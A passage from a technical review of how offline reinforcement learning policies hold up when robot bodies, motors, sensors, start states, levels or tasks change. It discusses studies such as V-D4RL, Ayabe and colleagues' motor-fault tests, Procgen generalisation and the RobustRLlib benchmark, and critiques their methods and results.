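V-D4RL also includes tests that change the robot's shape. This changes the physics, but a camera can show a longer leg that a list of joint angles may not reveal. Lu and colleagues wanted to see whether a policy could use this visual information to handle new bodies without extra data.

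Each robot had eight versions, ordered by the walker's leg length or the cheetah's torso length. The training data came in equal parts from the second, third, sixth and seventh versions. The fourth and fifth were for testing lengths between those in the data, and the first and eighth for lengths outside that range.

DrQ+BC scored 90.8 on the walkers in its data, 91.4 on the in-between lengths and 65.1 on the lengths outside the range. For the cheetah, the scores were 71.6, 65.1 and 43.2. So its score outside the range fell by 28% for the walker and 40% for the cheetah. Behaviour cloning lost 23% and 43%, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to value learning. Offline DV2, trained on random data, scored about the same on all the bodies, but its scores were low, at about 25 for the walker and 31 for the cheetah.

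Image observations clearly weren't enough for DrQ+BC and behavioral cloning to handle bodies outside the range of the data. Lu and colleagues didn't run the same test on policies that receive joint positions instead of images, so it is uncertain how much the images helped within that range.

### Motors that deliver the wrong torque

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, simulated faulty motors on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. They multiplied each command by its own error factor:

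$$\tilde{a}_t = a_t + \delta \odot a_t, \qquad -\epsilon \le \delta_j \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the proportional error of motor $j$. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant. The errors stayed the same throughout an episode, so they represent a lasting fault more than noise that changes at each step.

In the random condition, the simulator drew new errors for each episode. For the worst-case condition, Ayabe and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that starts with random error vectors, repeatedly combines them into new candidates, and keeps a candidate if it lowers the policy's average return. They ran a separate search against each trained policy for 30 generations.

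They trained three offline methods on D4RL data: TD3+BC, implicit Q-learning and BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the data. They also trained three online algorithms in the simulator: soft actor-critic, PPO and TD3. The table gives each group's average returns over 1,000 episodes per policy, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Robot | Training | No fault | Random faults | Worst faults found | Share of return kept under worst faults |
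|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 | 15% |
| Hopper | offline, medium data | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 | 37% |
| Hopper | online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 | 14% |
| HalfCheetah | offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 | 6% |
| HalfCheetah | offline, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 | 59% |
| HalfCheetah | online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 | 58% |
| Ant | offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 | none |
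| Ant | offline, medium data | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 | 43% |
| Ant | online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 | 25% |

The results of Ayabe and colleagues support the conclusion that policies trained offline on expert data are fragile, but not their broader conclusion that offline-trained policies are more fragile than online-trained ones. The policies trained on expert data were clearly more fragile than the online policies under the worst faults on HalfCheetah and Ant. Under the same kind of faults, policies trained offline on medium data kept at least as large a share of their return as the online policies on all three robots, and they earned more on Hopper and Ant. They also kept a larger share under random faults.

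The choice of fault size also made the expert-trained policies look worse. Ayabe and colleagues tested the offline policies with fault limits from 0.1 to 0.5, then chose a size at which the expert-trained policies' performance had clearly collapsed. When they reduced Ant's limit from 0.5 to 0.3, those policies averaged 1,689 under the worst faults instead of −1,280.

Averages also hide large differences between individual faults. For TD3+BC on Hopper with expert data, the average return under random faults was 2,027, with a standard deviation of 1,394. A single robot with the same motor errors on every run might hop almost normally every time or fall over every time.

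### Why expert-trained policies are fragile

Ayabe and colleagues give two related explanations. Expert data covers a narrow range of states and actions, and it contains no examples of how to act when a motor is faulty.

Coverage, the first explanation, can't fully account for the better results with medium data. It fits the comparison with expert data, which is less varied for HalfCheetah and Ant. But the medium-expert dataset includes all the medium data, so it covers at least as much, and policies trained on it still did worse under the worst faults than those trained on medium data alone, on all three robots. For HalfCheetah, the return was 1,817 with medium-expert data and 3,281 with medium data.

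Speed may be another factor. The HalfCheetah trained on expert data ran much faster than the one trained online, and a fast gait may tolerate less error in its motors. D4RL's expert data comes from a policy that was trained online. Testing that policy with the same faults would help separate the effect of offline training from that of speed, but Ayabe and colleagues don't report such a test.

To test the second explanation, they applied motor errors to the actions in the expert data and retrained the offline methods. Random errors made little consistent difference. Policies trained on data with worst-case errors failed even on healthy robots, and the average return on HalfCheetah fell from 10,814 to 857.

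The altered data in this experiment kept the original next states and rewards, so each record paired an altered action with the outcome of the original one. The experiment therefore doesn't test what a policy would learn from a faulty robot's log. Suppose a motor delivers 70% of each command and the robot needs a torque of 1. The policy should learn to request $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. Trained on the altered data, it learns to request 0.7, which the faulty motor turns into 0.49. Ayabe and colleagues acknowledge that the policy couldn't learn to compensate because the data lacked the outcomes of the altered actions.

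A better test would run a policy on robots with faulty motors and record both its commands and what happened. Even then, it is hard to identify a weak motor from the current state alone. The policy would need a memory of recent commands and their effects, or a single way of moving that tolerates many faults.

The follow-up, *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025), comes closer to this test by including the faults in training. It took TD3+BC policies trained on expert data and trained them for another million steps in the simulator. One group trained without faults, and another trained with worst-case faults in about half of the Hopper episodes and a tenth of the episodes for the other robots. The table gives normalised scores.

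| Robot | Training | No fault | Random faults | Worst faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | offline only | 111.1 | 62.9 | 13.7 |
| Hopper | plus practice without faults | 88.5 | 78.5 | 16.7 |
| Hopper | plus practice with worst faults | 84.3 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | offline only | 96.6 | 75.0 | 12.1 |
| HalfCheetah | plus practice without faults | 92.7 | 73.4 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah | plus practice with worst faults | 89.7 | 73.8 | 55.3 |
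| Ant | offline only | 119.9 | 86.6 | −21.0 |
| Ant | plus practice without faults | 127.7 | 103.4 | 32.9 |
| Ant | plus practice with worst faults | 130.0 | 99.6 | 91.6 |

On Hopper, practice without faults barely helped against the worst faults, while practice with them raised the score from 13.7 to 83.5. This is good evidence that Hopper's policy lacked experience of faulty motors. On HalfCheetah, practice without faults accounted for about two thirds of the improvement, so a large part of the original weakness had a cause other than inexperience with faults, and Ant's results fell between the two.

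Ayabe and colleagues also argue that conservative training can itself prevent a policy from compensating. If the right command for a weak motor is too far from the recorded actions, a method that has to stay close to those actions can't learn it. The argument is logically sound, but it applies only when the required command is that far away. In their experiments, keeping TD3+BC's imitation term during practice slowed learning and lowered the final scores only slightly, which suggests that the missing experience mattered more than the constraint.

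Offline training was a useful start for policies that later trained with faults. Policies trained from scratch in the simulator with worst-case faults scored only 57.0 on Hopper, 27.6 on HalfCheetah and 24.0 on Ant under the worst faults. Training with faults also lowered Hopper's score without faults by 27 points, so the most robust of the three Hopper policies ranks last on the standard D4RL test. A schedule that adjusted the frequency of faults to the policy's progress reduced this loss, and after three million steps Hopper scored 97.5 without faults and 81.5 with the worst ones.

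### Delay, bias and larger faults

RORL's random test is a reasonable model of a working sensor with a little noise, but a miscalibrated sensor makes the same error at every step. Suppose each unit of error pushes a robot one unit off course. After 100 steps, a constant error of 0.1 would push it 10 units off course, while independent random errors between −0.1 and 0.1 would typically push it only about 0.6. A perfect worst-case search would cover constant errors, but Yang and colleagues choose a new error at each step of their attacks and don't test constant errors separately.

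An error of 0.3 standard deviations is physically smaller when the reading varies less in the training data. The same value of $\epsilon$ may therefore represent a serious sensor fault for one dataset and a trivial one for another.

A small fixed limit on observation error doesn't represent delay well. If a reading changes by 0.2 standard deviations per step, a three-step delay makes it wrong by 0.6, twice the largest error in RORL's tests. The error also grows with the robot's speed. Ayabe and colleagues mention slow motor response as a common problem in real legged robots, but they simulate only proportional errors. The follow-up lists delay and motors that reach their maximum torque as cases its method doesn't cover. A motor already at maximum torque can't push harder to compensate for a fault, and a policy controlling delayed motors needs information about which commands haven't taken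 effect yet.

The proportional errors are a fair model of a worn or miscalibrated motor, but they don't cover a motor that stops completely or weakens during an episode. The worst-case versions are unlikely to occur by chance, since they need a particular combination of errors in several motors. They are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting average performance.

Bounded errors are a poor model of many ordinary changes in what a camera sees. DrQ+BC fell from 79.1 to 0.5 after a mild change of scenery, without any attacker having access to its networks. The change altered far more of the image than a small limit on each pixel would allow.

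## Experiments that change start states, layouts and tasks

Even when a robot's body, sensors and motors work as they did during data collection, it may face situations that the data doesn't cover. Someone may start the robot in an unusual position, rearrange the maze, as in ODRL, or set a new task. Researchers have also tested offline policies on new video-game levels, shopping requests and warehouse layouts, where the variety of the training data mattered more than its quantity.

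### Unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment

Unfamiliar states cause problems even in the unmodified environment. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that when an offline policy does badly, its choices in states outside the dataset are often a bigger problem than an inaccurate value function, which researchers usually blame.

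They measured a policy's error in a state as $(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2$, the squared difference between its action and an expert's, and averaged it over each of three sets of states. The training error uses states from the training data. The validation error uses held-out states from the same source. The evaluation error uses the states that the policy reaches when it runs in the simulator.

Suppose a policy's actions are off by 0.1 in states like those in the dataset and by 1 everywhere else. Its mean squared error is 0.01 in both training and validation. If it spends a fifth of its time during evaluation in states unlike those in the dataset, its evaluation error is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 1$, or about 0.21.

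Park and colleagues trained policies offline with implicit Q-learning on six D4RL tasks: two AntMaze tasks, a kitchen task and three with the Adroit hand. They then kept training them in the simulator and tracked the three errors as the policies improved. On many of the tasks only the evaluation error fell, while the training and validation errors often stayed flat. The evaluation error was also the best predictor of a policy's return.

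They conclude that offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can for states like those in the dataset. The flat curves don't fully support this, because they show that policies improved without moving closer to the expert on those states, but not that they were already close. The error can also mislead when two very different actions are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, as the paper acknowledges.

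In a second experiment, Park and colleagues re-encoded the ant's position in the maze without losing any information, then trained a cloned policy on each version of the data. The two policies had nearly identical training and validation errors but very different returns. Someone with only the logged data could not have told them apart by comparing their actions with held-out data.

More varied data helped. When Park and colleagues collected data from expert policies with different amounts of added noise, noisier data generally produced better policies for a maze task and the Adroit pen task, even though the recorded actions were worse. They also improved finished policies on many tasks by adjusting each action during the test:

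$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

This moves the action a small distance, set by $\beta$, in the direction that most increases its estimated value. But the estimate comes from the log, so the direction may be wrong if the physics has changed.

### Pushing a robot off the data

A mid-episode push has much the same effect as an unusual start, because the policy has to continue from a state it didn't choose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to end up outside the dataset: pushes from wind or people, the policy's own unfamiliar actions, and chance, which includes the draw of the start state. Most offline methods train the policy only on recorded states, so its behaviour after a push depends on how the neural network extrapolates.

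Their method, SCAS, trains the policy to recover. It takes a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ and adds random noise to $s$, giving a nearby state $\hat{s}$. A learned model $M$ predicts where the policy's action would lead from $\hat{s}$, and the method penalises the distance between that prediction and $s'$:

$$e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\lVert M(\hat{s},\pi(\hat{s})) - s'\rVert^2.$$

The first factor gives more weight to steps that led to better states. With $\alpha = 1$, a step that raises the value by 1 counts about seven times as much as one that lowers it by 1. The policy therefore learns to return to the more valuable parts of the data.

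Mao and colleagues trained policies on standard D4RL datasets, then added Gaussian noise of magnitude 0.5 to the policies' actions at test time, varying the number of noisy steps in each episode. SCAS did better than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC (an earlier method for returning to the data) at every level of perturbation, and its performance fell less as the number of noisy steps grew.

The smaller loss is better evidence of robustness than the higher scores under noise, because SCAS already scored much higher than the other methods on some datasets without noise. On hopper-medium it scored 102.5 in the ordinary test, against 64.7 for SDC, 59.3 for TD3+BC and 53.0 for CQL.

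On halfcheetah-medium-expert the ordinary scores were much closer, at 91.7 for SCAS and 90.7 for TD3+BC. But when Mao and colleagues plotted 50,000 states visited by each policy, TD3+BC's policy tended to enter states outside the data with very low values, while SCAS's policy stayed almost entirely within the data.

The test suits SCAS because SCAS is trained to handle small random disturbances. Between disturbances, the robot's physics also matches what the model learned from the log. A heavier torso would make the model's predictions wrong at every step.

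### Deleting part of the log

Another way to create unfamiliar states is to remove them from the training data. In *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2024) used a version of D4RL's large Maze2D dataset without any data around three locations, including the goal. The test maze is unchanged, so the experiment measures how well a method handles gaps in the data, not deployment shift.

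They compared two methods that produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The existing method, Diffusion-QL, also favours actions with high estimated values. Their own method, SRDP, adds a second task of reconstructing the state the network received, which discourages the network from ignoring the state when it chooses an action. The table gives normalised scores over five training seeds, with standard deviations. Scores well above 100 are common on this task.

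| Method | Full dataset | Three regions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL | 189.1 ± 15.3 | 13.1 ± 15.3 |
| SRDP, reconstruction weight 0 | not reported | 1.7 ± 2.3 |
| SRDP, reconstruction weight 0.75 | 203.6 ± 19.7 | 23.9 ± 20.4 |
| SRDP, reconstruction weight 1 | not reported | 35.0 ± 28.2 |

Removing the three regions lowered Diffusion-QL's score by 93% and SRDP's by 88%, both at a weight of 0.75. The deletion probably also removed most of the rewarded steps, since the ball earns a reward only near the goal. Ada and colleagues report that SRDP scored 167% higher than Diffusion-QL (35.0 against 13.1). With only five seeds and such variable results, that difference is about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. The comparison also uses the best of several weights.

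The simpler tests of SRDP gave clearer results. In one, a program is given a point in a square and must choose an action that depends on which quarter the point is in. The training points all came from a central patch covering 0.25% of the square. SRDP assigned suitable actions across the whole square, while an ordinary diffusion policy reproduced the overall mix of actions regardless of the quarter. On a real robot arm, with a training region covering 4% of the test region, the average mismatch with the correct actions was 0.071 for SRDP and 0.27 for the ordinary diffusion policy.

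In both tests, the boundaries between the quarters continue in straight lines beyond the training region, so a policy can succeed by extending a simple rule. Extending a rule wouldn't help if a deleted part of a maze contained a wall that appeared nowhere else in the data.

### New levels and new instructions

Researchers can also test a policy on held-out environments by collecting data from some levels or tasks and testing on others. A new case is in-distribution if it comes from the same random process as the training cases, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For a cleaning robot trained in 200 randomly chosen flats, another flat chosen the same way is in-distribution and a warehouse is out-of-distribution. But most of the new flat's states may be missing from the training data, so even an in-distribution task can consist largely of out-of-distribution states.

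*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large comparison of offline methods on held-out environments. Most of the tests used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. For each game, a program generates any number of levels with different layouts and graphics. The training data came from 200 levels, with another 50 for choosing settings and 100 for testing. These tests are in-distribution because the same program generated all the levels.

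The main dataset has a million steps per game from an expert agent trained online with the PPO algorithm. A second dataset of the same size mixes the expert's steps with those of an earlier version that performed half as well. Mediratta and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with BCQ, CQL and implicit Q-learning. They also tested two transformers, networks that choose an action from a sequence of recent steps. To check their implementations, they repeated the comparison with training and testing on a single level.

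| Training data | Tested on new levels, after training on 200 | Tested on the one level used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | cloning clearly best | cloning best, but many methods reached the maximum score |
| Expert and half-as-good | cloning best | offline reinforcement learning as good as cloning or better on most games |

The bottom row matters most because it shows that the ranking of methods depends on whether the test reuses the training environment. On a single level, offline reinforcement learning had its usual advantage over imitation when the data was lower-quality. It lost that advantage when the data came from many levels and the test used new ones.

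With the mixed data, cloning did better on new levels because it had learned the 200 training levels better. The average difference between training-level and test-level scores was similar for all the methods. Mediratta and colleagues note that existing methods usually fail to master even the training levels on Procgen. With expert data, however, the transformers generalised less well than cloning, coming close to it on the training levels but falling well behind on new ones.

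All the offline methods scored below PPO on both training and test levels. However, PPO had the advantage of training for 25 million steps, while the offline methods learned from one million.

Mediratta and colleagues then increased the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 while keeping the dataset at a million steps. Scores on new levels rose substantially, while scores on the training levels hardly changed. With 100,000 levels, the data contains about ten steps per level, compared with 5,000 when there are 200. Increasing the dataset from one million to ten million steps from the same 200 levels raised both scores slightly and left the gap between them about the same. This agrees with the theoretical result of Wang and colleagues that extra data from the same environments can't make up for having too few of them. Some of the improvement from adding levels may come from experts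 with more general behavior, because the expert that produced each dataset had trained on the same number of levels.

The last test used WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. A program receives a request, such as one for a blue electric foot grinder under 50 dollars, and has to find and buy a matching item. The shop stays the same, but a new request changes which purchases earn a reward. The training data was 452 recordings of people shopping, and the test used 500 new requests. Cloning earned a higher average score than CQL and BCQ on both old and new requests. BCQ completed slightly more of the old requests perfectly, but cloning perfectly completed the most new ones. With longer training, all three improved on the old requests and got worse on the new ones.

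### Teams of agents and data of mixed quality

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues report the opposite ranking in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They trained teams of agents on several tasks at once and tested them on tasks they had never seen. Depending on the environment, the agents fetch goods as warehouse robots, collect food together, connect pairs of points without blocking one another, or fight a simulated battle. The researchers chose test tasks that differ meaningfully from the training tasks, in features such as the number of agents or the size of the grid, so these tests are closer to the out-of-distribution case than Procgen's new levels are.

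They trained the same network separately with cloning, CQL and Oryx, a recent offline method for teams. The table gives average scores on the test tasks, where 1 is the best return of a team trained online on the same task.

| Environment | Oryx | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.587 | 0.620 | 0.415 |
| Food collection | 0.803 | 0.562 | 0.797 |
| Connecting points | 0.852 | 0.668 | 0.775 |
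| Battle | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| All test tasks | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.718 |

An offline reinforcement learning method came first in each of the four environments, but the winning method varied, and two of the leads were 0.01 or less. Across all the tasks, Oryx's lead over cloning was 0.034, about one standard error. CQL, which Mediratta and colleagues also tested, again finished behind cloning overall. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The clearest exception is the warehouse, where both methods beat cloning by a wide margin.

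Hidaoui and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the data. They recorded their teams at regular intervals throughout online training, so their datasets contain both poor and good play, and they say the earlier study used only expert data. That is wrong, because Mediratta and colleagues also used a mixed dataset, and they found the same ranking with it as with expert data.

A narrower version of the explanation could still be right. The Procgen mixture contains only an expert and a player half as good, and its average return is about three quarters of the expert's, so a clone of it copies fairly competent play. A log of a whole training run also includes poor play from early in training, which a value function can help a learner avoid. The warehouse data had the widest range of quality, and cloning did worst there. But most of the data for connecting points was expert play,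 and Oryx still beat cloning by 0.077.

An experiment on the warehouse data is inconclusive. Hidaoui and colleagues trained the three methods on recordings from either the first two thirds or the last third of online training. The early recordings gave the worst results for every method. The late ones improved scores on the training tasks, especially for CQL, but made little difference on the test tasks. CQL's large gain after the poorest play was removed would be odd if its advantage came from seeing poor play. The studies also differ in their networks and in the number of agents and training tasks, any of which might affect the ranking. A direct test would vary only the range of quality in the data and keep the levels and the network fixed.

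The two studies agree that variety in training helps. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average test score by 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in the battle, 2.9 for connecting points and 1.3 for food collection. Adding data from the same warehouse tasks improved scores on those tasks but not on new ones. Larger networks improved scores on new warehouse tasks.

Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best return on a new task:

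$$\text{shortfall} \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L \times (\text{distance to the nearest training task}).$$

The first term is the policy's largest shortfall on the training tasks, and $L$ limits how fast any policy's return can change as the task changes. More varied training tasks reduce the distance, which fits the experiments. The bound is a poor guide to the size of the improvement, because the method for calculating $L$ and the distance comes from the simulation lemma and is as loose as the lemma.

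### What a Procgen gap measures

Studies of held-out levels often report a generalisation gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on new ones. A small gap isn't necessarily good, because a policy that presses buttons at random has almost no gap. Keshari (2026) argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that researchers should also report the return of random play on both sets of levels, which takes only minutes to measure.

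Test results also depend on how actions are chosen from the trained policy. The policy assigns a probability to each button, and the tester can either sample a button from those probabilities or always press the most likely one. Keshari trained PPO agents online on eight Procgen games for eight million steps and tested the same agents both ways. These are the average returns on new levels for five of the games.

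| Game | Random play | Buttons drawn by probability | Most likely button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, the same agents scored about half as much as random play when they always pressed the most likely button, and five times as much as random play under the other rule. Keshari suggests that an agent that always presses the most likely button can get stuck repeating a failed move, though the experiments don't isolate the cause. The program in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment similarly kept giving a photograph the same wrong label. In Fruitbot, however, always pressing the most likely button helped.

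The gap between returns on training levels and new levels can be misleading, as in Heist. When the agents sampled their actions from the policy's probabilities, they returned 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on new ones, a gap of 1.54. Random play returned 3.54 and 3.15, so about 0.4 of that gap exists because the new levels were harder. The agents did no better than random play on the new levels. In a longer training run with different settings, the return was 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones, so the gap more than doubled although performance on new levels hardly changed.

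These agents trained online and on a small budget, so the figures don't carry over to offline policies. But the critique does apply to Mediratta and colleagues' finding that the methods had similar gaps, which means little without the scores themselves, where cloning was ahead. They put each game's scores on a fixed scale whose zero, in most games, is a little above random play. This provides a reference point, but an average over 16 games can still hide games like Heist, in which nothing transfers.

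The rule for choosing actions may matter more when a study compares cloning with Q-learning. Cloning learns action probabilities, so sampling from them is a natural way to test it, whereas Q-learning methods are built to take the action with the highest value. Keshari audited twelve other Procgen codebases and found that eleven tested on new levels. All eleven sampled actions from their policy-gradient agents, such as PPO, but in nine of them the evaluation code did not explicitly set this choice.

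### Pessimism and symmetry

Pessimism is a plausible cause when offline methods do badly in new environments, where much is unfamiliar. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether a method applies it consistently across equivalent situations.

Their example is a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder is fixed to a point on a circle, and the hand has to reach the circle's centre. The training data covers four shoulder positions, a quarter-turn apart, and the test uses positions all around the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which torques work best, so a policy that learns to ignore the rotation will succeed everywhere. But if the data contains many examples of a movement from one position and few from another, a pessimistic method will assign different values to the same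 movement.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove two theorems about networks that learn from a given set of pessimistic values. The first is that if the values are symmetric, meaning the same in all equivalent training situations, the policy will with high probability be optimal in new situations too. This holds however far the values lie below the true ones, provided that the best action keeps a large enough lead over the others. For example, lowering every action's value by 1,000 leaves that lead unchanged. The second is that for some problems, some mildly pessimistic values that aren't symmetric lead to a worse policy in new situations than extremely pessimistic symmetric ones, even though both produce optimal behaviour in training.

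The proofs assume infinitely wide networks and a policy that is already optimal in the training situations. Weltevrede and colleagues tested whether the results hold for ordinary networks by training them on the arm task with maximum pessimism from 0.01 to 10, using 50 seeds. With symmetric values, performance at new positions was close to optimal above a certain level of pessimism, even when pessimism was ten times the maximum return. With asymmetric values, performance fell as pessimism increased and was never better than with symmetric values.

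They also tested two ways of building the symmetry into implicit Q-learning and CQL. The usual way is to add rotated copies of the data and train as normal. The other is to penalise the policy during training whenever it responds differently to a state and its rotated copy. The penalty improved performance at new positions the most. This fits the theory, because the penalty enforces the symmetry directly and doesn't depend on the values being accurate.

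These results weaken the case for blaming pessimism itself for the failures on Procgen, but they don't explain those failures. The theorems assume a policy that has mastered its training situations, and the offline methods that Mediratta and colleagues tested hadn't mastered theirs. Weltevrede and colleagues also limit their claims to in-distribution cases, and the new shoulder positions all lie between positions in the data. To apply the penalty, a researcher must know in advance which situations are equivalent. A rotated arm needs the same torques as the original, but a heavier arm needs different torques, which a policy couldn't learn from any number of rotated examples.

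## Comparisons of many methods under a common set of shifts

Most experiments on changed environments compare only a few methods, and each research group chooses its own changes. For example, Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on robots with altered joints, while Yang and colleagues tested RORL with altered sensor readings, so their results don't show which method works better under either kind of change. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested both methods and 18 others under a common set of changes in *RobustRLlib*, a library they released in October 2026.

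### How RobustRLlib tests a policy

The library contains 23 algorithms: six standard, 15 designed for robustness, and two designed for both robustness and safety. The main comparison covers 20 of them, 12 of which learn offline. The four standard offline methods are implicit Q-learning (IQL), TD3+BC, MOPO and SynthER, which trains IQL on a dataset enlarged with artificial steps. The other eight are robust methods, including RORL and RFQI. Two more are based on IQL: ATLA-IQL trains against an adversary that corrupts its observations, and RSC-IQL rewrites the parts of logged states that a causal model marks as irrelevant. The remaining four learn models of the environment and train on the models' predictions.

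Chen and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, froze the resulting policies, and ran each policy for 20 episodes in every altered environment. They count each exact setting, such as Hopper with 90% of normal gravity, as one perturbation configuration. Of the 273 configurations, 220 are in the main comparison, half of them for offline methods. Another 44 isolate one kind of change, and the other nine include combined changes.

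| Task for offline methods | Training data | Mildest changes | Severest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d | medium-quality policies | gravity, body size or motor strength 10% above or below nominal | the same settings, 40% above or below |
| Adroit hand opening a door | expert policy | motors at 0.8 times nominal strength, or latch friction doubled | motors at 0.6 times, or friction at 5 times |
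| Ball in an open maze | D4RL's planner | motors at 0.4 times nominal, or 30 newtons of friction | motors at 0.05 times, or 75 newtons |
| Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft | half-trained policies | gravity or engine power 10% above or below nominal, or light wind | gravity 25% or engine power 40% above or below, or strong wind |

Each dataset has about a million steps. Most of the datasets come from Minari, but Chen and colleagues collected the Lunar Lander data themselves. Each task has only one dataset, so the comparison can't separate the effects of data quality and task. Ayabe and colleagues found that policies trained on expert data were especially fragile under motor faults. The library's locomotion results all come from medium data, so they may understate how much return a policy trained on expert data would lose.

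The four severity levels aren't comparable between tasks. At the mildest level, Hopper's motors are 10% stronger or weaker than normal, while the ball in the maze loses 60% of its motor strength.

Scores use D4RL's formula with the same reference returns under every change, so a drop in score measures lost return. For the maze and Lunar Lander, a score of 100 is IQL's return in the nominal environment.

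An earlier library, *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), has more tasks but fewer robust methods. It has over 60 tasks and can alter observations, rewards, actions or the environment, either at random or with an adversary. In one experiment the adversary was a large language model that was given a description of the task and generated false states for the robot. Gu and colleagues tested no offline methods. In most of their experiments the disturbance was present during both training and testing, so this was train-equals-test evaluation in a harder environment. They also tested PPO on HalfCheetah with noise only at test time, and its performance fell especially quickly.

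### How much the robust methods gain

Robust methods outscored standard ones at every severity level in RobustRLlib. Their average lead was 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts became more severe, so the lead may have shrunk less relative to the scores than it did in points.

These averages are hard to interpret because they pool online and offline methods. Six of the 14 robust methods and two of the six standard ones are online, meaning they trained in the simulator, and the online methods were tested on partly different tasks. One of them, DR-SAC, trains in simulators whose gravity, body size and motor strength vary by up to 10% for the locomotion robots. The mildest locomotion tests are at the edge of that range, so they are hardly a shift for DR-SAC.

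A fairer comparison is between each robust method and the standard algorithm it is built on. The table gives average leads in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type of robust method | Lead over its own base algorithm | Lead over all six standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| Online, varied training environments | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Online, modified learning algorithm | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
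| Offline, modified learning algorithm | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, generated future trajectories | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |
| Offline, modified data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |

The three methods that train on generated trajectories led the standard methods by 9.8 points, but all three are built on IQL and beat it by only 2.5. So about three quarters of their lead came from IQL, which was already strong. A reader who saw only the last column could easily credit that share to the robustness technique.

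The middle column covers only one method in each of the other two offline rows, ATLA-IQL and RSC-IQL. Chen and colleagues left out RORL, RFQI and RAMBO because the library has no matching base algorithm for them. ATLA-IQL scored about 11 points above the standard average, so the published averages imply that RORL and RFQI, the other two methods in its row, together averaged roughly one point below the standard average. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call RORL their strongest offline robust method. Either RFQI did very badly overall, or RORL was strong on only some of the tasks.

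Chen and colleagues suggest that the offline gains are small because fixed datasets cover few of the tested conditions and conservative updates leave little room for improvement. The first reason fits the theoretical argument that data logged in one environment can't determine how a changed environment behaves. DR-SAC can train under altered gravity, but an offline method has to extrapolate its effects from a fixed dataset. The larger online gains may therefore reflect access to a simulator as much as better algorithms.

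### Which changes each method handles best

Chen and colleagues used Hopper for the 44 configurations that isolate one kind of change. In one, the motors gradually lose 20% of their strength over 1,000 steps. In another, the torso gets a shove every 250 steps, and in a third, sensor readings arrive up to 16 milliseconds late.

DR-SAC did best under changes in physics, as its training would suggest, but it also did best under delay, which was not part of its training. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against false observations, did best with altered observations and also with altered actions. Among the offline methods, the best one depended on the kind of change.

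A method's intended purpose still partly indicates its strengths. In the main comparison, methods that explicitly model changes in physics did best under such changes, both online and offline. Factors other than its adversary may also contribute to ATLA-SA-PPO's lead. It trained for about five million steps, compared with one million for DR-SAC, and its policy can use information from the last 100 steps.

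Chen and colleagues also tested several changes at once, but only on the strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline method, RORL. They took the settings from earlier work on transferring policies from simulation to real robots. In the Hopper test, friction, body mass and motor strength vary, the motors are noisy, actions arrive late, and the robot is occasionally pushed. In the other test, a robot arm must push an object to a goal while physical parameters, sensor noise and the timing of its commands vary and the goal moves by 25 centimetres.

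Both methods fell below half their nominal scores, and the combined shifts did more damage than any single shift. Among the single shifts, changes in physics did the most damage in both tasks. On Hopper, delay was second and lowered the score by about two thirds, although each action was only one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) late. A hopping robot falls over if it corrects its balance too late. For the robot arm, moving the goal was second and lowered the score by about a quarter.

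### Whether the nominal ranking survives

To test whether nominal scores predict the order of methods under shift, a researcher could rank the 12 offline methods by nominal score, rank them again by average score under shift, and compute the rank correlation:

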